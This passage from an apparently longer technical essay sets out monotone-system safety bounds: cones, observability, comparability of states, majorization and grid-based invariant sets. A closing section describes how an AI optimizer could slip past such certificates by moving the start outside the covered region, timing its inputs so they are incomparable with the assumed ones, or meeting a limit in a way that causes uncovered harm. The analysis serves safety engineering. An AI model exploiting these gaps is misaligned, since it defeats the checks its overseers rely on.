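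Exact lumping to a single variable is rare because it usually depends on a coincidence. Eilertsen and colleagues study reaction networks whose rate constants can vary independently. They prove that the only linear lumpings that survive such variation are obvious ones, which leave out substances that no reaction uses or exploit totals that the reactions conserve. In their introductory example, a first substance turns into a second, which then degrades:

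$$\dot{x}_1 = -kx_1, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = kx_1 - \ell x_2.$$

Future values of the amount $x_1$ always depend only on its current value. The same is true of the combination $ax_1 + x_2$ only if $a = k/(k - \ell)$. With $k = 2$ and $\ell = 1$, this gives $a = 2$, but if the true $k$ is 2.1, $2x_1 + x_2$ no longer has this property.

Eilertsen and colleagues also cite a survey in which over 64% of the biological models in a public database had an exact lumping. However, a lumping may keep many variables, and a half-space order needs one that keeps a single variable. If the lumping condition fails by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the error over any fixed period is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$, so a bound that allows for this error may still hold.

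When the harm doesn't evolve on its own, it may do so together with a few other coarse variables. *CLUE* (2020) describes an algorithm that finds the smallest such set for models with polynomial equations. One of its examples is

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_2^2 + 4x_2x_3 + 4x_3^2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = 4x_3 - 2x_1, \qquad \dot{x}_3 = x_1 + x_2.$$

Let the harm be $x_1$. With $y_1 = x_1$ and $y_2 = x_2 + 2x_3$, the model reduces to

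$$\dot{y}_1 = y_2^2, \qquad \dot{y}_2 = 2y_2.$$

If $y_2$ starts non-negative, it stays non-negative, and raising it never slows the growth of $y_1$. The model therefore preserves the order that compares $x_1$ and $x_2 + 2x_3$. It preserves no orthant order in the original variables, because $x_2$ promotes $x_1$ when $y_2$ is positive, while $x_1$ suppresses $x_2$. Starting from the harm gave an order that the sign test would have missed.

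### The largest order for a given harm

For a linear model $\dot{x} = Ax$ and a linear harm $c \cdot x$, we can write down the largest cone that works:

$$K_{\max} = \{v : c \cdot e^{tA}v \ge 0 \text{ for all } t \ge 0\}.$$

The matrix $e^{tA}$ maps the difference between two states to their difference a time $t$ later. So $x$ is below $y$ in this order exactly when the harm from $x$ is at most the harm from $y$, now and at all later times.

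$K_{\max}$ is a closed convex cone because it is an intersection of half-spaces, one for each $t$. The harm respects its order, as setting $t = 0$ shows. The remaining claims also have short proofs:

- **The model preserves it.** If $v$ is in $K_{\max}$ and $s \ge 0$, then $c \cdot e^{tA}(e^{sA}v) = c \cdot e^{(t+s)A}v \ge 0$ for all $t \ge 0$, so $e^{sA}v$ is in $K_{\max}$ too.
- **It contains every other usable cone.** Let the model preserve $K$, with $c$ in $K^*$. If $v$ is in $K$, so is $e^{tA}v$ for every $t \ge 0$. Hence $c \cdot e^{tA}v \ge 0$, and $v$ is in $K_{\max}$.

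For the algae, let $D = v_1 - v_2$ and $S = v_1 + v_2$. The difference in the harm $x_1 + \kappa x_2$ at time $t$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-t}\left[(1 - \kappa)D + (1 + \kappa)e^{-2t}S\right].$$

The bracket is a straight-line function of $e^{-2t}$, which falls from 1 towards 0. It is therefore non-negative at all times exactly when it is non-negative at both ends, which gives

$$v_1 + \kappa v_2 \ge 0 \quad \text{and} \quad (1 - \kappa)(v_1 - v_2) \ge 0.$$

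| Harm | $K_{\max}$ | Angle | Can the orthant order bound it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $v_1 \ge 0,\; v_1 \ge v_2$ | 135° | Yes |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | $v_1 + v_2 \ge 0$ | 180° | No |
| $x_1 + 0.5x_2$ | $v_1 + 0.5v_2 \ge 0,\; v_1 \ge v_2$ | 108° | No |

For the toxic strain alone, $K_{\max}$ is the orthant widened by 45 degrees. For the total, $K_{\max}$ is a half-space, so the run from $(1, 1)$ bounds the total from every start between 0 and 1 in each strain, even though the same corner gave a false bound on $x_1$.

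The harm $x_1 + 0.5x_2$ is harder to bound. The worst start in the same box is $(1, 1)$ until about $t = 0.55$ and $(1, 0)$ afterwards, so no start in the box is above all the others. A bounding state $(y_1, y_2)$ does exist outside the box. It must satisfy $y_1 + 0.5y_2 \ge 1.5$ and $y_1 - y_2 \ge 1$, and $(4/3, 1/3)$ meets both conditions with equality. At $t = 0.5$ the run from there gives 0.43, while the true maximum over the box is 0.33, because a single run has to cover the whole box.

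A small change in the harm can shrink $K_{\max}$ abruptly. If the second strain has weight 0.99 instead of 1, the half-space becomes a wedge of about 90 degrees. The difference between the strains now contributes slightly to the harm, and because it decays more slowly than the total, it eventually dominates the harm. If the bound only has to hold for two units of time, we can drop the conditions for later times, which widens the wedge to about 165 degrees. The model doesn't preserve this wedge, but by construction, if it ranks two starting states, the order of their harms can't reverse within that period.

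In the two-substance network of Eilertsen and colleagues, the same kind of error does little damage. With $k = 2.1$, $\ell = 1$ and harm $2x_1 + x_2$, $K_{\max}$ is a wedge of about 179 degrees. The coarse variable that evolves on its own is $1.91x_1 + x_2$, which decays more slowly than the error. Ranking states by one number is therefore much safer when that number is the slowest-decaying part of the model.

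In a linear model, one run for each variable is enough to bound a linear harm over a box of starts, because the effects of the variables add up, so no order is needed. $K_{\max}$ is more useful as a limit on what any cone could achieve, including in nonlinear models. A cone that works for a nonlinear model must also work for the linear model given by its Jacobian at any single state, with the harm's gradient at any state as $c$, so it must lie inside every $K_{\max}$ computed this way. In the reactor whose coolant flow decays too slowly, for example, $K_{\max}$ for the temperature contains only the zero vector, because any nonzero difference between two starts makes the difference in temperature oscillate around zero.

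For a nonlinear model, we could define a largest order by placing $x$ below $y$ when the harm along the trajectory from $x$ never exceeds the harm at the same time along the trajectory from $y$. Whatever the model and harm function, the model preserves the order defined this way and harm is monotone in it. But the order need not come from a cone, and checking it requires comparing the two trajectories at all times.

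### The observability cone

In control theory, $K_{\max}$ is known as the observability cone. Benvenuti and Farina, in *A Tutorial on the Positive Realization Problem*, define this cone for a discrete-time model as the set of initial states from which the output is never negative. The cone is $K_{\max}$ when the output is harm and the initial state is the difference between two states. Ohta, Maeda and Kodama developed the continuous-time theory in the 1980s.

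The positive realization problem asks whether a linear system can be rewritten, perhaps with more variables, so that all its coefficients are non-negative. Let $b$ be the direction in which an input pushes the state. For a safety bound, $b$ is the step from a starting state up to the state that bounds it. Benvenuti and Farina present a theorem, due to Furstenberg and Picci, that such a rewriting exists exactly when the model preserves some polyhedral proper cone that contains $b$ and lies inside the observability cone. Each edge of the cone becomes a variable of the new model, which is monotone for the ordinary componentwise order. *K-monotonicity and feedback synthesis for incrementally stable networks* (2022) uses the same equivalence between preserving a polyhedral cone and having a positive version in a larger space.

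The observability cone itself may have too many faces to be practical. In one of Benvenuti and Farina's examples, three separate variables are multiplied by 1, 0.9 and 0.8 at each step, and the output is their sum. The cone then consists of the vectors with

$$v_1 + 0.9^k v_2 + 0.8^k v_3 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

and every $k$ contributes a face of its own. The componentwise order has only three faces, but it misses directions such as $(1, -1, 0)$, along which the difference in harm after $k$ steps is $1 - 0.9^k$ and so never negative.

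The observability cone can also contain a full line, when two starting states differ in a way that never affects the harm, so that someone watching only the harm could not tell them apart. *Characterization of Exact Lumpability for Vector Fields on Smooth Manifolds* (2016) reports a remark by Coxson that exact lumping is the extreme case, in which watching the coarse variables reveals nothing about the state except their own values.

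Even testing whether one direction $b$ lies in $K_{\max}$ is NP-hard in general, according to Grussler and Rantzer (2019), in *On second-order cone positive systems*. They look instead for a round cone

$$\{v : v^{\mathsf{T}}Qv \le 0,\; c \cdot v \ge 0\}$$

that contains $b$, where $Q$ is a symmetric matrix with one negative eigenvalue and the rest positive. They require that, for some numbers $\gamma$ and $\tau$,

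$$A^{\mathsf{T}}Q + QA + 2\gamma Q \preceq 0, \qquad Q + \tau cc^{\mathsf{T}} \succ 0.$$

Here $M \preceq 0$ means that $v^{\mathsf{T}}Mv \le 0$ for every $v$, and $M \succ 0$ means that $v^{\mathsf{T}}Mv > 0$ for every nonzero $v$. The condition with $\gamma$ ensures that $e^{2\gamma t}\,v^{\mathsf{T}}Qv$ never increases along a trajectory, so $v^{\mathsf{T}}Qv$ cannot become positive. The condition with $\tau$ ensures that the plane $c \cdot v = 0$ touches the cone only at its tip, so the difference in harm cannot change sign. For a fixed $\gamma$, finding $Q$ and $\tau$ is a semidefinite programme.

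A round cone may be much smaller than $K_{\max}$. In the earlier model that rotates in $x$ and $y$ while $z$ grows at a rate of 0.5, take the harm $z + x$. The round cone $z \ge \sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$ contains $(1, 0, z)$ only if $z \ge 1$. $K_{\max}$ contains it once $z$ reaches about 0.23, because $z$ has more than tripled by the time the rotation reverses the effect of $x$. Grussler and Rantzer also construct systems whose output never turns negative, though no round or polyhedral cone is enough to prove it.

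### Several harms at once

If one run has to bound several harms, all their gradients must lie in $K^*$. For linear models and harms, the largest usable cone is then the intersection of the individual cones $K_{\max}$.

This may leave a very small cone. For the algae, the conditions for the toxic strain are $v_1 \ge 0$ and $v_1 \ge v_2$, and those for the harmless strain are $v_2 \ge 0$ and $v_2 \ge v_1$. Only the ray $v_1 = v_2 \ge 0$ satisfies all four, so an order that works for both harms can compare two starting states only if they differ by the same amount in both strains.

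The toxic strain and the total are easier to combine. Their common cone, $v_1 \ge v_2$ and $v_1 + v_2 \ge 0$, is a right-angled wedge, and the state $(1.5, 0.5)$ is above every starting state in the box. At $t = 0.5$, the run from that state bounds the toxic strain by 0.53 and the total by 0.45. Using separate orders, with runs from $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, gives 0.41 and 0.45, so the extra run lowers the bound on the toxic strain by about a fifth.

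Unless simulation takes a great deal of compute, it is better to give each harm its own order. The certificates don't interfere with one another, and together they prove that every limit holds. The same approach works for a safe region with flat sides, since each side is a limit on one linear harm.

### Harms with a safe middle range

Some quantities are dangerous at both extremes. A reactor, for example, may run away if it is too hot and freeze if it is too cold. If $x_1$ is the temperature relative to the target, a natural harm function is $h(x) = |x_1|$. Its gradient is $(1, 0)$ above the target and $(-1, 0)$ below it. If both vectors are in $K^*$, every $v$ in $K$ has $v_1 = 0$. Any single order that can certify this harm therefore compares only states at the same temperature, which makes it too limited to be useful.

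We can split the bound on the harm into an upper limit on $x_1$ and an upper limit on $-x_1$. A model that preserves a cone $K$ also preserves the reversed cone $-K$, so if $K$ suits $x_1$, then $-K$ suits $-x_1$. The same proof of monotonicity therefore covers both limits, though each limit needs its own run.

Take the reactor with a coolant decay rate of 3, the cone with edges $(0, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$, and the same box of starts as before, with temperature and flow both between 0 and 1. The highest start is again $(1, 0)$, and the lowest is $(0, 1)$, at the target with the most coolant. The temperature in the run from $(1, 0)$ never exceeds 1. The run from $(0, 1)$ is

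$$x_1(t) \approx -0.447\left(e^{-0.38t} - e^{-2.62t}\right),$$

which reaches its lowest value, about $-0.27$, after 52 seconds. Every start in the box therefore stays between $-0.27$ and 1.

Checking two bounding runs works when the safe range lies between two dangerous extremes, but it fails when the danger lies in the middle. A turbine may be safe below 40 revolutions per second and above 50, but shake itself apart in between. If the lower run stays below 40 and the upper run above 50, both runs are safe, but a trajectory between them may sit at 45. The two runs can certify the turbine only if they are both on the same side of the dangerous band at every moment.

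## Which states a bound covers

A run from a bounding state limits the harm only from states below that state. In the two-tank example, the bound from $(6, 2)$ did not cover the start $(9, 1)$ because the two states were incomparable. In a model with many variables, most pairs of states are incomparable. Under many orders, any two different states with the same total are also incomparable.

### States that share a total

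An operator who knows only that ten reservoirs hold 10 units of water in total can't tell whether each holds one unit or the first holds all ten. If the harm is the largest amount in any one reservoir, it is 1 in the even state and 10 in the concentrated state. A run from the even state does not bound the harm from the concentrated one, because neither state is below the other in the componentwise order. Moving up in that order means raising some entry without lowering any, which raises the total, and these two states have the same total.

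The same argument works for other cones and other coarse variables. Suppose the operator sees $c \cdot x$, where $c$ is in the interior of the dual cone $K^*$. Then any two different states with equal $c \cdot x$ are incomparable.

To prove this, suppose that $x \preceq y$ and $x \ne y$, and let $v = y - x$, which is a nonzero vector in $K$. For a small enough $\varepsilon > 0$, $c - \varepsilon v$ is still in $K^*$, so its inner product with $v$ is non-negative:

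$$(c - \varepsilon v) \cdot v \ge 0, \quad \text{and hence} \quad c \cdot v \ge \varepsilon |v|^2 > 0.$$

So $c \cdot y$ is strictly larger than $c \cdot x$, and the two readings cannot be equal.

States with the same reading therefore form an antichain, meaning that no two of them are comparable in the partial order. The comparison result therefore does not extend a bound from one of these states to any other.

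The lemma requires $c$ to be in the interior of the dual cone. It doesn't apply to the total under the 135-degree wedge $W$, because the total's weights $(1, 1)$ lie on an edge of the dual. One edge of $W$ is $(-1, 1)$, which moves water to the second tank without changing the total, so $(7, 1)$ is below $(6, 2)$ in the order of $W$ even though both total 8. But the dual of any cone that contains no full line has an interior, so every partial order defined by such a cone has some coarse variables to which the lemma applies.

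Reporting more totals may not help. If the operator sees a subtotal for each region, two states with the same subtotals also have the same grand total, so they are still incomparable. The operator needs information that distinguishes states within a region.

Nearly equal totals also restrict which states are comparable. If $x \preceq y$ componentwise and their totals differ by $\delta$, the differences $y_i - x_i$ are non-negative and add up to $\delta$, so none exceeds $\delta$. Two states whose totals differ by 0.1 units are therefore comparable only if no reservoir differs by more than 0.1 units.

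### How often two states are comparable

Pick two states at random in $n$ dimensions. Suppose that the differences between them in the $n$ coordinates are independent and each is equally likely to be positive or negative. The states are comparable componentwise only if all the differences have the same sign, which has probability

$$2 \times 2^{-n} = 2^{1-n}.$$

This is 50% for two variables, 25% for three and about 0.2% for ten.

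For a general cone, suppose instead that every direction from one state to the other is equally likely. The states are comparable if this direction lies in $K$ or $-K$. For a proper cone, $K$ and $-K$ overlap only at zero, so the probability that the states are comparable is twice the share of directions in $K$, called the cone's normalized solid angle. For the orthant this share is $2^{-n}$, which gives the same formula as before.

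In ten dimensions, even wide cones make few pairs of states comparable. The cone of vectors within 45 degrees of an axis makes only 1.5% of pairs comparable. To reach 50%, it has to extend to about 77 degrees from the axis. Its dual then extends to only 13 degrees, so the cone can bound a harm only if the harm's gradient always lies within 13 degrees of that axis.

These figures depend heavily on the coordinates being independent. Suppose instead that each coordinate's difference is the sum of its own term and a term shared by all coordinates, with every term drawn independently from the same continuous symmetric distribution. All the differences are positive when the negated shared term is smaller than each of the $n$ other terms. Since it has the same distribution as they do, it is the smallest of the $n + 1$ with probability $1/(n+1)$. All the differences are negative with the same probability,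 so two states are comparable with probability $2/(n+1)$, or 18% for ten variables. A heavy storm that raises every reservoir at once makes states more likely to be comparable, while moving water between reservoirs makes them less likely to be, and the probability is zero if the total is fixed.

An engineer also chooses bounding states deliberately. If each of the ten coordinates ranges from 0 to 1, a bounding state with every entry at 0.9 covers 35% of the box, and one with every entry at 0.99 covers 90%. A state in the middle of the box covers only 0.1%. A recorded state from normal operation is more likely to be near the middle, so it may cover almost none of the box.

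### A common upper bound

The simplest cure is to find one bounding state above all the states of concern. If those states form a bounded set and the cone has a non-empty interior, such a state always exists. Let $e$ be a vector in the interior of $K$, so that $K$ contains every vector within some distance $r$ of $e$. Let every state of concern lie within a distance $R$ of a point $p$. Then

$$y = p + \frac{R}{r}\,e$$

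is above all of them. For any such state $x$,

$$y - x = \frac{R}{r}\left(e + \frac{r}{R}(p - x)\right),$$

and the vector in brackets is within $r$ of $e$, so $y - x$ is in $K$.

This $y$ may be far higher than necessary. The best choice would be a least common upper bound, one that is below all the others. For the componentwise order, we find it by taking the largest value of each coordinate over the states of concern. The same method works for a simplicial cone, which in $n$ dimensions has exactly $n$ edges, all linearly independent. If $H$ is the square matrix whose rows describe the cone's faces, we take the largest value of each entry of $Hx$ over those states and multiply the resulting vector by $H^{-1}$. Every proper cone in the plane is simplicial, and so is the cone that compares A + C, B + C and C.

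By a classical theorem, least upper bounds exist for all pairs of states only if the cone is simplicial. The round cone $z \ge \sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$ is not simplicial, so some pairs have no least upper bound, such as $(-1, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 0)$. A point is above both if its height is at least its horizontal distance from each. The lowest such point is $(0, 0, 1)$, and no other common upper bound is below it, so it is the only candidate for the least upper bound. But $(0, 1, \sqrt{2})$ is also a common upper bound, and $(0, 0, 1)$ is not below it because the step from the first to the second would have to be in the cone, and the step from $(0, 0, 1)$ to $(0, 1, \sqrt{2})$ is $(0, 1, 0.41)$, which is outside. With such a cone, an engineer has to choose among incomparable bounding states, and the best choice depends on the harm.

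Even a least upper bound may be a state for which nobody has validated the model. If ten reservoirs share at most 10 units of water, the least upper bound of all possible states has 10 units in each reservoir, or 100 in all. The real system may never hold that much, and the model's formulas for pipes and spillways may be wrong at such levels. If the signs of the derivatives change there, the comparison fails. Even if the model is valid and monotone there, the bound may be too high to be useful.

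A conservation law can make a common upper bound useful without another run. Suppose that the model is monotone componentwise and never changes the total. Let $z$ take the larger of $x_i$ and $y_i$ in each coordinate. The run from $z$ stays above the runs from $x$ and $y$, and its total always exceeds that of the run from $y$ by

$$\sum_i \max(x_i - y_i,\, 0).$$

In each coordinate, the run from $z$ therefore exceeds the run from $y$ by at most this amount, and hence so does the run from $x$. For the tanks, with $x = (9, 1)$ and $y = (6, 2)$, the amount is 3 metres, so the second tank is never more than 3 metres fuller in the run from $(9, 1)$ than in the run from $(6, 2)$. The bound is loose, since the true excess never reaches 1 metre, but it applies to a start that the comparison result could not cover.

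### Covering a budget with a staircase

Safety specifications often limit a total, such as the fuel a plant stores or the amount an AI system spends. Suppose the states of concern have $d$ non-negative entries that sum to at most $B$. A single state that bounds them all must have every entry at least $B$, so its entries sum to at least $dB$. We can reduce this excess by using many bounding states, each for a different way to divide $B$ among the entries.

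If $B$ is divided into $m$ equal units of size $B/m$, the bounding states are all the states whose entries are positive whole numbers of units adding up to $m + d - 1$. These cover every state within the budget. Rounding each positive entry of such a state up to a whole number of units adds less than one unit, and rounding each zero up to one unit adds exactly one. If any entry is positive, the rounded total is therefore less than $m + d$ units, and since it is a whole number, it is at most $m + d - 1$. If every entry is zero, the rounded total is $d$, which is also at most $m + d - 1$. Raising some entries, if necessary, then gives one of the bounding states.

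The number of bounding states is

$$\binom{m + d - 2}{d - 1},$$

and each has a total that exceeds the budget by a fraction $(d-1)/m$. With $m = 1$ this is the single bounding state above. For an overshoot of 10%, $m$ has to be $10(d-1)$.

| Variables | Runs at 100% overshoot | Runs at 10% overshoot | Fewest runs possible at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 210 | at least 100 |
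| 5 | 35 | 123,410 | at least 10,000 |
| 10 | 24,310 | about 1.6 trillion | at least 1 billion |

The last column follows from the antichain of states that use the whole budget. Let $y$ be a bounding state with a total of $1.1B$. The states below it with a total of exactly $B$ are $y - u$, where $u$ has non-negative entries that add up to $0.1B$. These states fit inside a copy of the antichain scaled to a tenth of its size, which has $0.1^{d-1}$ of its volume. Any cover therefore needs at least $10^{d-1}$ bounding states.

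If all ten variables play the same role in the model and in the harm, one run covers every reordering of its starting state. Each state has at most $10!$ reorderings (about 3.6 million), so the staircase still needs more than 430,000 runs.

Linear models avoid this growth because they do not need the order. If the model is linear and the harm is convex in the state, the harm at any later time is convex in the starting state. Over the budget, the harm is then largest either at zero or at a starting state that puts the whole budget into one variable, so $d + 1$ runs are enough.

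### Ranking equal totals by concentration

Majorization can compare states that the componentwise order cannot. It ranks states with the same total by how concentrated they are. A state $x$ is below $y$ if their totals are equal and, for every $k$, the sum of the $k$ largest entries of $x$ is at most that of $y$. For example, $(4, 4, 4)$ is below $(6, 4, 2)$, which is below $(12, 0, 0)$. Some pairs remain incomparable, such as $(6, 3, 3)$ and $(5, 5, 2)$. The first has the larger maximum, but its two largest entries add up to 9, while those of the second add up to 10.

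Under weak majorization, the total of $x$ can be smaller than that of $y$. The state $(B, 0, \dots, 0)$ is then above every state within the budget $B$, so one run might replace the 1.6 trillion. This works only if the harm and the dynamics are both monotone in this order, and both conditions are hard to satisfy.

Reordering the entries of a state does not change its place in the order, so the harm must not depend on which entry is which. On sorted states, with $x_1 \ge x_2 \ge \dots \ge x_n$, weak majorization is a K-order. Its cone consists of the vectors whose first $k$ entries have a non-negative sum, for every $k$. The edges of this cone move an amount from one entry to the next larger one, or add to the smallest. By the gradient condition from the previous section, a smooth symmetric harm respects the order if, on sorted states,

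$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_1} \ge \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_2} \ge \dots \ge \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_n} \ge 0.$$

In other words, adding a little to a larger entry must do at least as much harm as adding it to a smaller one. The sum of squares satisfies this if all the entries are non-negative. The largest entry is not smooth, but it preserves the order by definition. The level in one reservoir does not preserve the order, because it is not symmetric. The number of reservoirs above a limit of 4 units is symmetric, but it does not preserve the order either, since it falls from 2 to 1 when $(5, 5, 0)$ becomes $(10, 0, 0)$.

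Now take $n$ identical tanks, each connected to every other by an identical pipe. The sum $S_k$ of the $k$ largest depths then obeys

$$\dot{S}_k = kS_n - nS_k.$$

A higher total $S_n$ never slows the growth of any other $S_k$, and the total stays constant, so the model preserves weak majorization. A run from $(B, 0, \dots, 0)$ therefore bounds the depth of the deepest tank for every start within the budget.

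Many models that spread things out do not preserve the order. Suppose three tanks stand in a row, and in each step the first two share their contents equally while the third keeps its own. No step can make a state more concentrated. But $(0, 1, 3)$ is less concentrated than $(4, 0, 0)$, and after one step they become $(0.5, 0.5, 3)$ and $(2, 2, 0)$. The deepest tank is now 3 units deep in the run that started lower in the order and 2 units deep in the run that started higher, so a certificate that used the run from $(4, 0, 0)$ as an upper bound on depth would be false.

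We can still use the fact that concentration never increases. If $x$ is below $y$ in the order, the harm from $x$ at any later time is at most its initial harm, which is at most the initial harm at $y$. In the example, no tank that starts within a budget of 4 units ever exceeds 4. This bound needs no simulation, but it does not improve with time. Bounding the harm from $x$ by the falling harm along the run from $y$ requires a proof that the model preserves the order.

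Suppose that several identical cities do not interact, and that each city's next number of cases is a function of its current number. If the function is non-decreasing and convex, the model preserves weak majorization, but it may not if growth levels off. For example, if cases double each day up to a maximum of 10 per city, the total stays at 10 from $(10, 0)$ but rises to 20 from the less concentrated start $(5, 5)$, so the worst case for a fixed number of initial infections is to have them spread out.

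### Safety certificates from recorded trajectories

When engineers have only recordings of a system, they cannot start a run from a bounding state of their choice. *Trajectory-based Safety of Monotone Systems* uses recorded points as bounds instead. For any state $x$, its method finds the last recorded point above $x$, say at time $t$. If the system is monotone, the successor of $x$ is below the recorded point at time $t + 1$. The number $1/(t+1)$, which the paper calls an upper dominance function, therefore never increases as the system moves. A lower dominance function does the same with recorded points below $x$.

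If a state is not below any recorded point, the upper function gives it a default value greater than 1. This value provides no useful information about the state, but the lower function or another recording may.

The method adds non-negative multiples of these functions to a constant and searches for coefficients that make the result a barrier certificate. The certificate must be positive at every unsafe state and at most zero at every initial state. The recorded runs may pass through unsafe states. As in the method of Alavi and colleagues, checking two corners of a box of states is enough to cover the whole box, but the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

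One test models five species that help one another, with populations between 0.1 and 10. All start between 4 and 6, and a state is unsafe if every population is at most 2 or every population is at least 8. Using two recorded runs of 400 steps, the search took 7.3 seconds and returned

$$-0.069 + 0.066\,Q + 0.151\,P,$$

where $Q$ is the lower dominance function of a run that starts low and $P$ is the upper dominance function of one that starts high. As printed, this certificate fails its own conditions. The state with every population at 2 is unsafe, so the result should be positive there. But the low run starts below this state, so $Q$ is at most 1, and the whole high run is above it, so $P = 1/401$. The result is at most $-0.0026$.

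The system is nevertheless safe, which we can confirm by running the model's equations for one step from each of two states. From $(4, 4, 4, 4, 4)$ every population rises, so a trajectory that starts above this state stays above it and never has all populations at or below 2. From $(7, 7, 9, 7.5, 9)$ every population falls, so a trajectory that starts below this state stays below it, and its first population never exceeds 7. The paper's method is for engineers who cannot run these steps because they have neither equations nor a simulator.

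The comparison also depends on the step size. *Trajectory-based Safety of Monotone Systems* describes the population model as monotone for time steps up to 2.2. On this box the limit is about 0.49, because with a longer step, increasing the second species from near 10 can lower its next value. The experiment used a step of 0.2, which is below this limit.

In a second test, which designs a controller for traffic on two road segments, the search took 0.2 seconds with two recorded runs. The method assumes that the system is monotone for the componentwise order and that its states stay in a bounded region. For safety verification, each recording must end close to where the run would stay for ever, and for controller design, each must end with a step up or down in the order. If there are disturbances, engineers must also be able to calculate the allowance described in the section on learned models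 and shift the recorded points by it. Extending the method to other cones is left for future work.

### Bounding a controller's choices on a grid

A failed search for a safe controller may mean that none exists or only that the bounds are too loose. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* separates these cases with two simplified models on the same grid. The pessimistic model represents each cell by its highest corner, and the optimistic model uses the lowest. If a controller keeps the pessimistic model safe, engineers can adapt it to the real system. If no controller keeps the optimistic model safe, none exists for the real system. Both results require a lower-closed specification.

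The main example is a car that follows another. The state consists of the gap between them and the following car's speed, and the order ranks smaller gaps and higher speeds as worse. With a grid of 20 by 14 cells, the two models disagree about many states. With 280 by 60 cells, the pessimistic model finds almost all the states from which the car can stay safe. A three-variable version uses 20 by 14 by 14 cells. The reported results include grid sizes but no running times.

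The same approach works from data. To bound where a cell can go under a given input, the method finds records that start above the cell with at least as high an input, and takes the lowest bound their successors provide. If no such record exists, the bound is the entire state space. In the basic version, the records come from runs with the worst disturbance.

A guarantee on accuracy therefore needs a record just above every cell for every input. Even with only two variables, a 70 by 20 grid and 10 inputs give 14,000 combinations of cell and input. The paper calculates that hitting a small target box for every combination with 90% confidence takes 517,939 random samples, and 918 of 1,000 simulated trials with that many samples succeeded. If engineers can choose where the system starts, they can place the samples deliberately and need only 14,000.

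### Computing invariant sets in real time

A system can stay safe forever if it starts in a set of safe states where, from each state, some action keeps it in the set whatever the disturbance. One can find the largest such set on a grid by starting with all the safe cells and repeatedly removing those from which no action is guaranteed to keep the system in the set. If the dynamics are monotone and the safe cells form a lower-closed set, the set left after each round of removals is also lower-closed.

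Older "lazy" methods therefore store only each set's maximal cells, which form an antichain. On a grid with $N$ cells along each of $d$ axes, the antichain has at most about $N^{d-1}$ cells, while the full set can have up to $N^d$. But testing whether one cell is in the set can require comparing it with every cell in the antichain, so each round takes up to about $N^{2(d-1)}$ comparisons.

*Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* replaces the antichain with a table of heights. Along any one axis, the cells of a lower-closed set form an unbroken column from the bottom, so one number per column describes the set. Testing whether a cell is in the set then takes a single look-up, and in each round a binary search finds each column's new height. The columns are independent within a round, so a graphics card can process many at once.

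In tests on one graphics card, three-variable driving problems with a billion cells took 17 to 42 milliseconds. With $10^{14}$ cells they took 8 to 70 seconds, and a five-variable problem with $10^{11}$ cells took 4.9 seconds. For one car-following problem with a billion cells, the original lazy method did not finish in 20 minutes, and a version improved with the height table took 126 seconds.

The method saves one dimension. With 100 cells along each of ten axes, the table would still hold $100^9 = 10^{18}$ heights, more than any computer can store. The method also needs an orthant order that the dynamics preserve and for which the safe set is lower-closed.

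The paper also applies the method to a simulated left turn across oncoming traffic. The car waits for one oncoming vehicle to pass and then turns before the next arrives. Each phase needs its own three-variable set on a grid of $10^{10}$ cells. Recomputing a set when the oncoming cars change speed takes 62 to 77 milliseconds on average.

Being further forward and faster is worse while the car waits but better once it turns, so the two phases use opposite orders on position and speed. A state may belong to both safe sets even though the action that keeps the car in one takes it out of the other. Combining certificates that use different orders is safe when the controller is fixed, but when each certificate shows only that some safe action exists, one must also check that a single action satisfies both. The demonstration does not check this, and its controller only penalizes leaving the safe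 sets, so there is no formal guarantee that the car stays inside them.

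## How an optimizer reaches states the bound does not cover

An optimizer is any process that searches for actions that score well on some objective. If the assumptions of a monotone bound hold, no search can break the bound. But a search can find starting states, actions and harms that the bound does not cover, including some that would almost never arise by chance.

### What no choice of inputs can do

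Angeli and Sontag treat an input as a function of time and put no condition on what produced it. So if a run starts below the bounding run's initial state, and its input is always at or below the bounding run's input in the partial order, its state stays below the bounding run's state. This holds whether the input comes from a thermostat, a person or an AI system that compared a billion plans. It also holds for an AI that reacts to the state, because the AI still produces one particular input signal in each run.

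For the componentwise order, the test for this property is the Kamke condition together with

$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial u_j} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every variable } i \text{ and every input } j.$$

Take the two tanks again, and let an AI control a valve that adds water to the first tank at a rate $u$ between 0 and 0.1 metres an hour:

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_2 - x_1 + u, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_1 - x_2.$$

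The bounding run starts at $(6, 2)$ with the valve fully open, which gives

$$x_2(t) = 4 - 2e^{-2t} + 0.05t - 0.025(1 - e^{-2t}).$$

This reaches the top of the 4-metre wall after about 104 minutes. If the tanks start below $(6, 2)$, no way of operating the valve can make the second tank overflow before then.

### Four exits

The guarantee holds only if the starting state is below the bounding state. An AI may affect whether it is, even if nobody asked the AI to choose the start. If engineers compute a new bound every morning from a typical state, what the AI did the day before determines whether the actual state is below that typical state. Moving 3 metres of water from the second tank to the first turns $(6, 4)$ into $(9, 1)$, which is incomparable with $(6, 2)$.

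The inputs can also be incomparable. Suppose the AI can add up to 1 metre of water over ten hours, and the engineers assume that it will add 0.1 metres an hour. If it adds the whole metre at the start instead, its input is higher than the assumed input at first and lower afterwards, so neither input is always below the other. Starting from $(6, 2)$, the level in the second tank follows $4.5 - 2.5e^{-2t}$, and the tank overflows after 48 minutes instead of 104. The engineers can repair the bound by comparing the total amount added so far instead of the rate. Of each metre added to the first tank at time $s$, a share $(1 - e^{-2(t-s)})/2$ is in the second tank at time $t$. This share is larger when $s$ is earlier, so adding the whole metre at the start gives an upper bound on the second tank's level under every other schedule.

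Third, a state can be lower in the order and still be more harmful. If the only limit is a maximum level for the second tank, an AI can comply by draining that tank completely. Each state along the way is lower in the order than the one before, so the certificate covers them all. But if the second tank also supplies coolant, the certificate doesn't cover the harm from running out.

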